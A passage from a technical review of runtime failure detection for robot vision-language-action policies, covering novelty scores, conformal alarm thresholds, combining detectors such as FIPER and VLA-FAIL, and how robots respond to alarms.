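The table compares the three estimators' average results over all five tasks in the 2025 experiments by Römer and colleagues. For detected failures, the last column shows when the alarm came, as a share of the time limit.

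| Estimator | Failures caught | Successes without alarm | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA clustering | 99% | 24% | 0.61 | 9% |
| logpZO | 55% | 84% | 0.69 | 35% |
| RND-OE | 89% | 45% | 0.67 | 18% |

PCA clustering raised early alarms in almost every failed run, but also in three quarters of the successful ones. logpZO and RND-OE had similar balanced accuracy, but logpZO missed many more failures and raised far fewer false alarms. As with ACE, the researchers tuned the averaging period and threshold type for each method, which affects the balance between missed failures and false alarms. logpZO raised far more false alarms in the group's 2026 tests than it had in 2025.

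### Last-layer Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding is from the training average, relative to how much the training embeddings vary in that direction. For an embedding $f$, training mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, its square is

$$(f - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)$$

If the familiar embeddings follow a single normal distribution, an exact logpZO score equals the squared Mahalanobis distance, which, unlike logpZO, requires no additional network.

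Suppose the plate and the mat each have an average position of 0.5. The sum of their positions averages 1 and has a variance of 0.16. The difference between their positions is unrelated to the sum and has a variance of only 0.0002, due to measurement error. The score is the squared deviation of the sum from 1, divided by 0.16, plus the squared difference divided by 0.0002.

| Plate | Mat | Part from the sum | Part from the difference | Score |
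|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 800 | 801 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 56 | 0 | 56 |

The second scene is closer to the average than the first in ordinary distance, but its score is 200 times as high because the plate was never off the mat in the data. The third scene, which the autoencoder and RND missed, also gets a clearly raised score. The method still describes all the training data with one average. If familiar embeddings form two groups at −1 and +1, the average is 0, and a new scene halfway between them scores 0, as with logpZO.

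Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, adapted this distance to VLAs. They read the numbers just before the network's last layer, which they call features. The policy has one set of features for each action in the chunk. After fine-tuning, the software passes the training data through the policy once and computes a separate mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$ for each position $j$ in the chunk. The score for an observation $o$ is the largest distance at any of the $H$ positions:

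$$\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,H\}}\; \big(f^*_j(o) - \mu_j\big)^\top \big(\Sigma_j + \lambda I\big)^{-1} \big(f^*_j(o) - \mu_j\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a very small number, such as $10^{-6}$, that ensures the matrix can be inverted.

The star in $f^*$ indicates that randomness has been removed from the features. In a flow-matching policy, the last-layer features depend on the observation, the partly formed chunk and how far generation has progressed, so the same scene would give different features with each new noise sample. Seligmann and colleagues draw one noise sample and use it for every observation, always at the first step of generation. At that step the policy normally receives pure noise whatever the scene, so the fixed sample is familiar input everywhere. Halfway through generation, the chunk already depends on the scene, so one that suits a grasp on the left would be unfamiliar input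 in a scene that requires a grasp on the right.

Seligmann and colleagues measured the benefit on real tasks with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every failure ranks above every success. With RND as the estimator and the VLA π0.5 as the policy, the area was 0.73 with the fixed-noise features and 0.49 with features from random noise and all generation steps. With the Mahalanobis distance, using separate statistics for each position also raised the area, from 0.74 to 0.98 for X-VLA on a mixer task and from 0.43 to 0.69 for π0.5 on a drawer task.

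This score works well when the policy repeats a failed action in a loop or makes a default movement that does not fit the scene. It can miss failures where the features stay normal, such as when the policy confidently stops early or does not follow its instruction. Seligmann and colleagues therefore also check whether successive action chunks are consistent.

### Kernel variance

Keller and colleagues store embeddings from the demonstrations and calculate how well these cover a new embedding. Their score is the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, the statistical model that Menda and colleagues compared with their ensembles. This uncertainty depends only on where the embeddings are, so calculating it doesn't require the demonstrator's actions.

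The kernel $k$ measures the similarity of two embeddings $z$ and $z'$. It is 1 if they are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\ell$:

$$k(z, z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

For stored embeddings $Z$, the score is

$$u(z) = k(z,z) - k(z,Z)\,\big(K_{ZZ} + \lambda I\big)^{-1} k(Z,z)$$

The matrix $K_{ZZ}$ contains the similarities between all pairs of stored embeddings. The ridge $\lambda$ is a small number that represents noise in the examples and keeps the calculation stable. The first term, always 1, is the uncertainty before any examples, and the second is the amount of uncertainty that the stored examples remove.

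With a single stored example at distance $r$, a bandwidth of 1 and a ridge of 0.001, the formula becomes

$$u = 1 - \frac{e^{-r^2}}{1.001}$$

| Distance from the stored example | Similarity $k$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

The effect of a second stored example on the score depends on where it lies. An exact copy of the first adds no information, so the score at distance 1 stays at 0.63. If the second example is on the opposite side of the new scene, also at distance 1, the score falls to 0.35. With a short bandwidth, however, a scene in a wide gap between two groups of examples scores close to 1, so kernel variance avoids the error that logpZO and the Mahalanobis distance make there.

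Kernel variance never exceeds 1, and it is nearly the same for all scenes more than a few bandwidths from the data. The Mahalanobis distance keeps growing as scenes get farther from the data, so it can rank a very strange scene above a moderately strange one where kernel variance cannot.

The bandwidth determines what counts as near. If it is too short, every new scene looks unfamiliar, and if it is too long, none does. Keller and colleagues set the bandwidth from the data for one version, which uses embeddings from the part of SmolVLA that processes images and text. The software first rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, much as the Mahalanobis distance does. It then measures the distance from each stored embedding to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where $k$ is about the square root of the number of stored examples (39 for 1,500 examples). The bandwidth is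 chosen so that the similarity is 0.5 at the median of these distances.

A second version reads features from the part of SmolVLA that generates actions. It also starts from fixed noise, but runs nine of the policy's ten generation steps before reading the features. The partly formed action chunk therefore fits the scene, but this requires running most of the generation again.

### One estimator per input

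Keller and colleagues call each estimator a head, because it reads numbers from the policy's network without changing them. They also fitted separate raw heads to the table camera, the wrist camera, the instruction and the arm's measured state. These read each input before the network mixes it with the others. Heads score on different scales, so the software converts each score to a percentile of that head's scores in ordinary scenes.

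The table shows how well each raw head distinguished altered from unaltered starting scenes, as AUROC.

| Change | Table camera | Wrist camera | Instruction | Arm state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction translated into German | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Table camera shifted 4 cm and turned 6° | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrist camera image black | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
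| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Familiar instruction for objects not in the scene | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The values of 0.50 mostly follow from which inputs each head reads, since the score of a head that reads only the instruction cannot change with the camera image. The pattern of scores can still help locate a problem. A high score from only one camera's head suggests a fault in that camera, while high scores from both cameras' heads suggest that the scene or the lighting has changed.

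In the last row, the instruction and the scene are each familiar, and only their combination is new. Heads that read the same parts of the network after the inputs have mixed can detect this, with an AUROC of 0.81 for the mixed instruction head and 0.99 for the mixed arm-state head. Mixing makes these heads less specific, though, so the mixed instruction head also reacted to a black wrist image, with an AUROC of 0.94.

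It is harder to tell which input is unfamiliar once the robot is moving. When Keller and colleagues switched to another task's instruction during a run, the raw instruction head stayed at 0.50 because the new instruction was familiar too. The raw arm-state head rose to 0.68, presumably because the arm moved into positions that were unusual at that stage. An engineer who looked only at the raw heads might suspect the arm. Keller and colleagues suggest using the heads to decide what help the robot needs, such as checking the wrist camera or rephrasing an instruction, but they did not test this.

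### Why the choice of embedding matters

On raw pixels, a distance score depends on how many pixels change and by how much, regardless of what the pixels show. Suppose a greyscale image has 96 by 96 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. If a bowl covering 100 pixels disappears and each of those pixels changes by 0.5, the squared distance from the original image is 25. If the room lights make all 9,216 pixels brighter by 0.1, the squared distance is about 92, so the estimator would rate the slightly brighter light as more unfamiliar than the missing bowl.

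A policy's embedding can filter out some of this irrelevant change. Keller and colleagues' raw wrist-camera head distinguished images with mild, harmless noise from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.82. The head on the action-generating part of the network had an AUROC of 0.59, so it would have raised fewer needless alarms.

The same filtering can remove important differences. In feature collapse, a network maps clearly different inputs to almost the same embedding. One of the policies in the plate-and-mat example sends the gripper to $0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$, where $x_1$ is the plate's position and $x_2$ the mat's. An estimator that receives only this value gets 0.78 when the plate is at 0.9 and the mat at 0.5, and also when both are at 0.78. The first scene therefore looks familiar, and no distance, density or kernel computed from that value can distinguish the two.

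A less extreme loss of information may explain why one of Keller and colleagues' whole-policy heads missed the wrong gripper position, with an AUROC of 0.50, although the raw arm-state head detected it every time. The whole-policy head combined eight numbers for the arm's state with 2,880 for the images and instruction, then compressed them to 512. Keller and colleagues list averaging, compression and feature collapse as ways relevant differences can disappear. Engineers can train a network to preserve distances between inputs better, but this means changing and retraining the policy.

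Three estimators performed almost equally well on average when Seligmann and colleagues gave them the same fixed-noise features. For X-VLA, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.92 with RND, 0.91 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.90 with logpZO. For π0.5, the values were 0.73, 0.72 and 0.76, respectively. The estimators differed more on individual tasks, and most of the RND and logpZO results came from a single training run. Still, replacing the fixed-noise features with noisy ones lowered RND's value for π0.5 by 0.24, six times the largest average difference between estimators.

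A policy that ignores its instructions may produce almost the same late features for "pick up the soup" and "pick up the sauce". An estimator that uses those features would then also miss the difference, while one that uses the raw instruction would detect unfamiliar wording. However, Keller and colleagues' raw instruction head detected a single typo as well as it detected a translation into German, with an AUROC of 1.00 for both.

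## Combining the scores and setting the alarm threshold

A detector produces a new score each time the policy generates an action chunk. To decide when to raise an alarm, engineers usually have the software smooth these scores over time and compare the result with a threshold. If they run several detectors, they also have to decide whether one high score is enough or all of them must be high.

### Smoothing the scores

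A single high score is weak evidence that the robot is failing. A reflection on the bowl may confuse the policy in one image and be gone from the next, while a failing robot tends to produce high scores for several rounds in a row. Many detectors therefore average or add up the scores in a sliding window of the most recent rounds. The table shows a three-round window on two invented runs.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
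|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful run, score | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Successful run, average | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Failed run, score | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Failed run, average | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The successful run has the highest single score, so any threshold on single scores that caught the failure would also stop the successful run. A threshold of 3 on the averages triggers the alarm only in the failed run, in round 5.

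A longer window removes more of these brief peaks but delays the alarm. Lee and Har average five scores. In their 2025 tests of windows from 1 to 50 rounds, Römer and colleagues found that the best length was 1 round for RND-OE, 15 for logpZO and 45 for ACE, so a length that suits one score may be poor for another. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) average the policy's embeddings before scoring them. Their detector, which learns from labelled failures, worked best on the VLA π0 with windows of eight steps, and the policy also replans every eight steps.

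Some detectors add up every score since the start of the run. Agia's monitor Sentinel does this with STAC, a score for how much the policy's action distribution changes from one chunk to the next. The total depends on how long the run lasts. If every round scores 1, a success that takes 20 rounds totals 20, and a failure that runs to a 40-round time limit totals 40. A threshold of 30 catches the failure only because the robot is taking too long. Römer and colleagues found that accumulated scores could be more accurate than a sliding window but raised the alarm much later, and that accumulated scores did best on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones.

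Run length can also make a detector look better in tests than it is. *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate failure monitors, cites an experiment in which a simple count of action chunks reached an AUROC of 1.00. In the same experiment, the AUROC of a monitor that tracks task progress fell from 0.98 to 0.64 after controlling for run length.

### A threshold from successful runs

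Most recent systems set the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses past scores to keep false alarms below a chosen rate $\delta$. The engineer runs the policy in ordinary conditions until it has succeeded $n$ times, and records the highest smoothed score in each of these calibration runs. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these maxima, where

$$k = \big\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \big\rceil$$

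and the brackets mean rounding up. The method uses the maximum because one score above the threshold is enough to raise an alarm. A successful run avoids a false alarm only if its highest score stays at or below the threshold.

The formula follows from counting ranks. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions as the calibration runs, its maximum is equally likely to be in any place when all $n+1$ maxima are sorted. It is at or below the threshold if it is in one of the first $k$ places, which has probability $k/(n+1)$. The formula gives the smallest $k$ that makes this probability at least $1-\delta$.

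| Successful runs | Allowed false alarms | $(n+1)(1-\delta)$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18.9 | 19th smallest maximum |
| 20 | 5% | 19.95 | 20th smallest, which is the largest |
| 10 | 10% | 9.9 | 10th smallest, which is the largest |
| 10 | 5% | 10.45 | None |

With 20 successful runs and $\delta = 0.1$, a new success exceeds the threshold only if its maximum score is among the two highest of the 21, which has a probability of 9.5%. With 10 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula calls for the 11th smallest of ten values, which doesn't exist. No finite threshold gives the guarantee in that case, and an infinite one would never raise an alarm. An engineer needs at least 19 successful runs for a false-alarm limit of 5%, and at least 99 for a limit of 1%.

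When the threshold is the largest maximum score from the calibration runs, one unusual run can set it too high. Seligmann and colleagues used 20 runs and a limit of 5%, and warn that a single outlier can make the detector miss most failures. This may have happened when they stacked Jenga blocks with the VLA π0.5. Their Mahalanobis score ranked failed runs above successful ones fairly well, with an area of 0.73 under the precision-recall curve, but only 3% of the failures exceeded the threshold.

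Some systems leave out the "+1" in the formula. One is *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects failures from a graph of the objects in the scene and describes its false-alarm rate as approximate for this reason. The omission matters most when there are few runs. For their 2026 tests, Römer and colleagues set the threshold at the 0.9 quantile of the maxima. With ten runs, this is roughly the ninth-smallest maximum, and a new successful run exceeds it with a probability of up to 2/11, or 18%.

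Even with the correct formula, the limit holds only on average over the calibration sets an engineer might collect. With 20 runs and $\delta = 0.1$, about 7% of these sets give a true false-alarm rate above 20%.

### Thresholds that change during a run

Scores often follow a pattern during a task. They may be low while the arm moves through empty space and higher when the gripper closes on the bowl. A constant threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms during the grasp, so it may miss a score that is unusually high for the approach.

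One solution is a conformal band. The software uses some of the calibration runs to compute the average score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$. For each other run, it finds the largest deviation from this average at any time. It then sets $b$ to a high quantile of these deviations. In the simplest version, the threshold is $\mu_t + b$, which rises and falls with the normal pattern. Because each run contributes its largest deviation, the limit on false alarms still applies to the whole run.

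Römer and colleagues also tested a more sensitive threshold, which I will call per-moment:

$$\gamma_t = \mu_t + z_{1-\delta}\,\sigma_t$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the calibration scores at time $t$, and $z_{1-\delta}$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of the standard normal distribution, about 1.28 for $\delta = 0.1$. This threshold limits false alarms at each moment but not over the whole run. If the scores in 30 rounds were independent and each had a 10% chance of triggering a false alarm, 96% of successful runs would have at least one. The true figure is lower because scores in neighbouring rounds are similar, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover this threshold.

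Both the band and the per-moment threshold rely on successful runs following a similar schedule. If the gripper misses the bowl and succeeds on its second attempt, every later step is delayed, and the software compares the scores with calibration scores from the wrong stage. Late in a run, there may also be no calibration scores to compare with. Seligmann and colleagues chose a constant threshold because the time needed to put cubes in a drawer varied greatly between runs.

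### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only successful runs, so it doesn't ensure that the detector catches any particular share of failures. Even a detector that outputs random numbers would satisfy it. With $\delta = 0.1$, such a detector would raise an alarm in about 10% of successful runs and about 10% of failed runs of the same length.

Agia points out that a guarantee about failures requires examples of failures. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, collected 3,180 attempts and marked when each failure began. They trained a small network on a VLA's embeddings and chose its threshold to meet two targets, a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of failures detected before they began. On familiar tasks, both targets held whenever the procedure found such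 a threshold, compared with 57–71% of cases for other detectors. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40–86% of cases, and in at most 21% for the other detectors.

The rank argument requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, so its guarantee does not hold for unseen tasks or the other changed conditions the detector is meant to notice. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and different operators among the changes that can invalidate a threshold, and recommends recalibrating robots in long-term use.

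When conditions change, a detector can still rank runs well even though its old threshold no longer separates successes from failures well. Lee and Har calibrated each detector on 50 successes in ordinary scenes and kept the threshold when they moved the objects. In one group of tasks, ACE had an AUROC of 0.84 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.63. Their own score, based on copies of the policy with altered weights, had an AUROC of 0.96 and a balanced accuracy of 0.90, so its threshold worked much better after the move.

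### FIPER requires two warnings

FIPER, a 2025 system by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only if the novelty score RND-OE and the action entropy ACE exceed their thresholds at the same time. Both scores come from a single policy, so FIPER doesn't use an ensemble.

Each score alone raises false alarms. RND-OE can be high in new scenes that the policy handles well, and ACE can be high in familiar scenes with varied demonstrations. Römer and colleagues expected both scores to be high together mainly when the robot was about to fail. They also tried a weighted sum, which did no better and added a weight to tune.

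The FIPER experiments covered five tasks. In simulation, a robot pushed blocks into boxes of the same colour, stacked blocks, or pushed a T-shaped object into place. In the real world, one robot folded a rope into a pretzel and another pushed a chair under a table. Each simulated task had 50 successful runs for calibration, and each real task had 10. The table compares FIPER's balanced accuracy with that of its two parts, each with its own best window and threshold type.

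| Task | Test runs | RND-OE alone | ACE alone | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 800 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Push-T | 300 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel | 20 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Chair | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

FIPER's average of 0.78 was the highest of all the methods tested, but almost all of its lead over ACE comes from the two real tasks, which had 20 test runs each. On the 1,500 simulated runs, adding RND-OE to ACE made hardly any difference. The sliding window also contributed little to the chair result. FIPER's best windows were 25 and 50 rounds long, and no chair run lasted more than 22, so both scores were totals over the whole run.

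Römer and colleagues then compared this AND rule with an OR rule, which raises an alarm if either score is high. The last column shows the average alarm time in detected failures, as a share of the time limit.

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without alarm | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Per-moment | 91% | 65% | 0.78 | 30% |
| AND | Band | 72% | 84% | 0.78 | 47% |
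| AND | Constant | 59% | 87% | 0.73 | 45% |
| OR | Per-moment | 100% | 5% | 0.53 | 2% |
| OR | Band | 98% | 18% | 0.58 | 8% |
| OR | Constant | 93% | 43% | 0.68 | 20% |

With the per-moment threshold, the OR rule caught every failure but raised an alarm in 95% of successful runs, usually almost immediately. The AND rule caught 91% of failures and raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest that the OR rule with a constant threshold may still be preferable where a failure could injure someone, because it catches 93% of failures and raises the alarm earlier than any version of the AND rule.

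FIPER's main results use the per-moment threshold, which has no guarantee. The band has a guarantee and reached the same balanced accuracy, but it caught fewer failures and caught them later.

The AND rule keeps the false-alarm guarantee of the individual detectors. It raises an alarm only when both scores are too high, so it can't go off in more successful runs than ACE's alarm does. Under the OR rule, the two detectors' false alarms can add up, so the limit on the false-alarm rate is $2\delta$.

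Both rules exceeded their false-alarm limits in the tests. With constant thresholds, and averaged over values of $\delta$ from 1% to 10%, the AND rule raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs and the OR rule in 57%. The mean $\delta$ was 5.5%, so the average limits were 5.5% for AND and 11% for OR. Most test scenes differed from the calibration scenes, so the guarantee did not apply to them. Römer and colleagues also trained RND-OE on the same runs they used for calibration. A network tends to give lower scores to runs it was trained on than to new ones, which makes the threshold too low. Ten calibration runs were also too few for every value of $\delta$ except 10%.

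### VLA-FAIL requires only one

In VLA-FAIL, Seligmann and colleagues use the OR rule to combine their last-layer Mahalanobis distance with action chunk consistency (ACC), which measures how much the policy changes its plan.

ACC uses actions that the policy has planned but not carried out. In the bowl task, the 15 unused actions of each chunk covered the same period as the start of the next chunk. If the policy is following a steady plan, the two versions should nearly match. For $K$ overlapping actions, ACC compares the planned gripper positions in each of the three spatial directions $d$:

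$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3}\frac{1}{v_d}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big|a^{\text{old}}_{i,d} - a^{\text{new}}_{i,d}\big|$$

Here $v_d$ is the distance between the lowest and highest position in the new plan, with a small minimum to avoid dividing by zero when the robot is stationary. Dividing by it makes the same change count for more during slow, precise movements. Suppose the old plan in one direction was 10, 12 and 14 cm and the new plan is 10, 11 and 12 cm. The average change is 1 cm and the new plan covers 2 cm, so this direction scores 0.5. If the new plan covered 20 cm, the same average change would score 0.05.

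A policy may also change its plan in a run that is going well, for instance by switching from the near rim of the bowl to the far one. Seligmann and colleagues therefore smooth ACC, adding 10% of each new value to 90% of the previous smoothed value. After a lasting jump in the raw score, the smoothed score takes seven rounds to rise halfway to the new level. The Mahalanobis distance needs no smoothing and often triggers the alarm earlier.

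ACC needs no extra action samples, but the plans must overlap. The simulated policies that Lee and Har tested carried out every chunk in full, so ACC would have no overlap to compare.

Seligmann and colleagues chose OR because the two scores detect different failures. ACC is better suited to detecting jerky movements, and the Mahalanobis distance is better suited to detecting repeated failed actions. The table shows their results on real tasks with π0.5.

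| Task | Caught by ACC | Caught by Mahalanobis distance | Caught by OR rule | Successes without alarm, OR rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 82% | 3% | 82% | 86% |
| Kitchen | 89% | 1% | 89% | 88% |
| Stack T | 35% | 53% | 66% | 100% |
| Mixer | 17% | 24% | 33% | 100% |
| Drawer | 50% | 61% | 69% | 67% |

An AND rule can't catch more failures than the weaker of its two detectors, so it would have caught at most 1% in the kitchen task. The OR rule caught 89%, the same as ACC alone. But in the drawer task, the OR rule raised more false alarms than either detector alone. It raised no alarm in 67% of successful runs, compared with 75% for ACC and 88% for the Mahalanobis distance. Agia warns of the same problem with Sentinel, which also raises an alarm if either of its two detectors does.

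Each design suits the detectors it combines. RND-OE and ACE each caught about 90% of failures but raised many false alarms, so FIPER could give up a few detections in exchange for fewer false alarms. The detectors in VLA-FAIL had strict thresholds and often missed failures, but most of their alarms were correct. An engineer can measure each detector's false alarms on successful runs, but needs some failed runs to find out whether the detectors miss the same failures.

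### An ensemble with a novelty estimator

No robot system published since mid-2025 appears to combine an ensemble of policies with a separate novelty estimator in one alarm. FIPER comes closest, but it uses only one policy.

Römer and colleagues' 2026 results on the real arm put bounds on how well such a combination could perform. With the same thresholds, an AND rule for the disagreement score VFD and the novelty estimator logpZO would catch at most 60% of failures, the share VFD catches alone, with false alarms in at most 13% of successes. An OR rule would catch at least 90% of failures, the share logpZO catches alone, with false alarms in at least about 50% of successes. Neither rule is clearly better than using one score alone, although thresholds chosen for the combination might improve the results.

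### How many alarms are real

An operator who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the robot is failing. This depends on how often the robot fails as well as on the detector. If $\pi$ is the share of runs that fail, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + (1-\text{TNR})(1-\pi)}$$

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Take 1,000 runs of a robot that fails 5% of the time, with FIPER's AND rule and per-moment threshold:

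| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 45.5 |
| Successes | 950 | 332.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 378 |

Only 45.5 of the 378 alarms (12%) are real. If half of the runs failed, as in the pretzel test, 72% of the same detector's alarms would be real. With the OR rule and a 5% failure rate, about 5% of alarms would be real, which is no better than stopping runs at random.

The 12% may be too pessimistic for a robot in ordinary use, because Römer and colleagues measured false alarms mostly in altered scenes. But at this failure rate, a detector that catches 91% of failures could raise false alarms in at most 4.8% of successes if half of its alarms are to be real. FIPER's lowest false-alarm rate in these tests was 13%, with the constant threshold, which also reduced the share of failures it caught to 59%.

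Podolinsky and colleagues add a lower bound on the share of alarms that are real to their two targets, so that an operator can interpret an alarm directly. Any such figure has to be recalculated when the failure rate changes. If a policy improved from failing in 5% of runs to 1%, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 12% to under 3% with the same detector.

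## What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm protects people and objects only if the response to it is better than carrying on. Suppose the harm would cost $F$, and its probability is $p$ if the robot continues and $q$ if it responds. If the response itself costs $R$, for example in lost time, it is worthwhile when

$$(p-q)\,F > R$$

For the robot that fails in 5% of its runs, only 12% of the alarms were real, so $p$ is 0.12. Even a response that prevents every failure is then worthwhile only if it is less than 12% as bad as a failure. A short pause usually meets this condition, but calling someone from the next room may not if the robot is only handling a plastic bowl.

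The robot's response to an alarm can also cause harm. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a delivery drone that lands when its camera system becomes unreliable. Landing in a field is safe, but landing in a tree or on a road creates a new hazard.

### Stopping a robot arm

The simplest response is to stop, but a robot arm can stop in several ways, and the choice matters if it is holding something. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the model OpenVLA-OFT begin a task in simulation, then transferred control to a copy trained not to do that task. Some copies never turned on a stove when they controlled the arm from the start, but almost always did when they took over partway. Others stopped short of putting a wine bottle on its rack but dropped the bottle.

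Liu and colleagues then trained a copy to hold still, keeping the arm in place and leaving the gripper open or closed as it was. The table compares this copy with one trained to return the arm to its home position. Incidents include dropped objects.

| Policy after takeover | Completed the forbidden task | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Returns home | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Holds still | 1.3% | 0% |

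These were forbidden tasks rather than failing runs, but an alarm also interrupts a robot partway through a task. Liu and colleagues included only tasks in which a scripted hold had already proved safe, so an alarm could trigger the script directly, without retraining. Holding still would be a bad response if the arm were pressing against someone or holding a pan over a flame.

### Switching to a cautious controller

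A moving vehicle may need to keep steering after an alarm. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) presents a system for this, SODA-MPC. It uses model predictive control (MPC), in which the software plans several steps ahead, carries out the first few and plans again.

In SODA-MPC, ten small networks predict where a pedestrian will go, and the car normally plans around their average prediction. An alarm is raised when the variance of the predicted positions, measured in the direction where they differ most, exceeds a conformal threshold. The car then ignores the predictions and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach. If a pedestrian can run at up to 3 metres per second, for example, the car has to stay out of a circle with a 6-metre radius after two seconds.

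Contreras and colleagues ran each controller in 20 simulations. A car that always relied on the ensemble got past an ordinary pedestrian in 70% of runs, compared with 60% for SODA-MPC. In another test, the pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car. The car that relied on the ensemble collided, while SODA-MPC avoided every collision. A car that always used the cautious controller also avoided collisions but consistently failed to reach its goal.

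The detector flagged 91.3% of the abnormal behaviour and 4.4% of the normal behaviour. In a test with a larger prediction model, where a single alarm flagged the whole trajectory, it flagged 91.7% of abnormal trajectories and 13.9% of normal ones. Someone running at a car is an extreme case, so these rates may not hold for subtler behaviour. Contreras and colleagues also warn that the cautious controller may be too conservative in crowded scenes, where the circles around several pedestrians could cover the whole road.

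The switch helps only if a safe action still exists when the alarm comes. Sinha and colleagues therefore have the robot always maintain a fallback plan alongside its normal one. The fallback uses only sensors that will still work if the camera system fails, and it must reach a recovery set, a group of states in which a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For a drone, this could be standing on suitable ground with the motors off. The software changes the normal plan only as much as needed to keep a fallback available, so the drone might take a slightly longer route over fields.

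Sinha and colleagues tested the approach on simulated aircraft steering along a runway by camera. Without a fallback, all 20 aircraft ran off the runway after it began to rain. With the fallback and a calibrated alarm, the researchers could certify safety in new conditions from far fewer examples than they would need to retrain the network. The method still requires equations for the vehicle's motion and some examples of the new conditions.

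### Caution by degrees

A robot can also become more careful gradually as disagreement rises. Lütjens and colleagues preferred this because abrupt switches to a safety controller can make driving uncomfortable and unpredictable. Unpredictable braking can cause a collision if the driver behind has too little time to react. They also decided against making the robot slow down whenever it was uncertain, because slowing down is not always safe, for instance on a motorway.

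Their robot chooses among 11 directions of movement. For each one, an ensemble predicts the probability $P$ of a collision, and the robot picks the direction with the lowest cost:

$$\lambda_v\,\mathrm{Var}(P) + \lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}(P) + \lambda_g\,t$$

Here $t$ is the estimated time to reach the goal, and the weights $\lambda_v$, $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_g$ were 200, 25 and 2 after training. The table uses invented predictions to show how the variance term can change the choice.

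| Movement | Mean of $P$ | Variance of $P$ | Time to goal | Cost without variance | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close past the pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.040 | 5 s | 12.5 | 20.5 |
| Wide detour | 0.10 | 0.005 | 7 s | 16.5 | 17.5 |

The variance term makes the robot take a detour instead of passing close to the pedestrian. In simulation, it reduced collisions when Lütjens and colleagues added noise to the pedestrian's measured position and speed or hid either one. When observations dropped out at random, the robot collided about as often with the variance term as without it, but took longer to reach the goal without it.

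Adding the variance to each direction's cost requires no alarm threshold, but it works only if some directions are less uncertain than others. If the variance is equally high in every direction, every cost rises by the same amount and the robot chooses the same direction as it would have without the variance. The robot then needs another response, such as stopping or calling for help.

### Planning for the most pessimistic member

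Ensemble members can also rate whole plans. In robust imitative planning, a method from Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, each member $k$ estimates the probability $q_k(y \mid x)$ that an expert driver would follow path $y$ in scene $x$. The car looks for the path whose lowest rating is as high as possible:

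$$\arg\max_y\;\min_k\;\log q_k(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a car trained only on ordinary junctions reaches a roundabout, and its three members give these log-probabilities:

| Path | Member A | Member B | Member C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | −1 | −1 | −7 | −3 | −7 |
| Around the curve | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Member A alone and the average would both send the car straight across. The pessimistic rule picks the curve because member C assigns the straight path a very low probability.

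Filos and colleagues trained cars in one simulated town and tested them on road layouts that were not in that town. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the destination without an accident or traffic violation.

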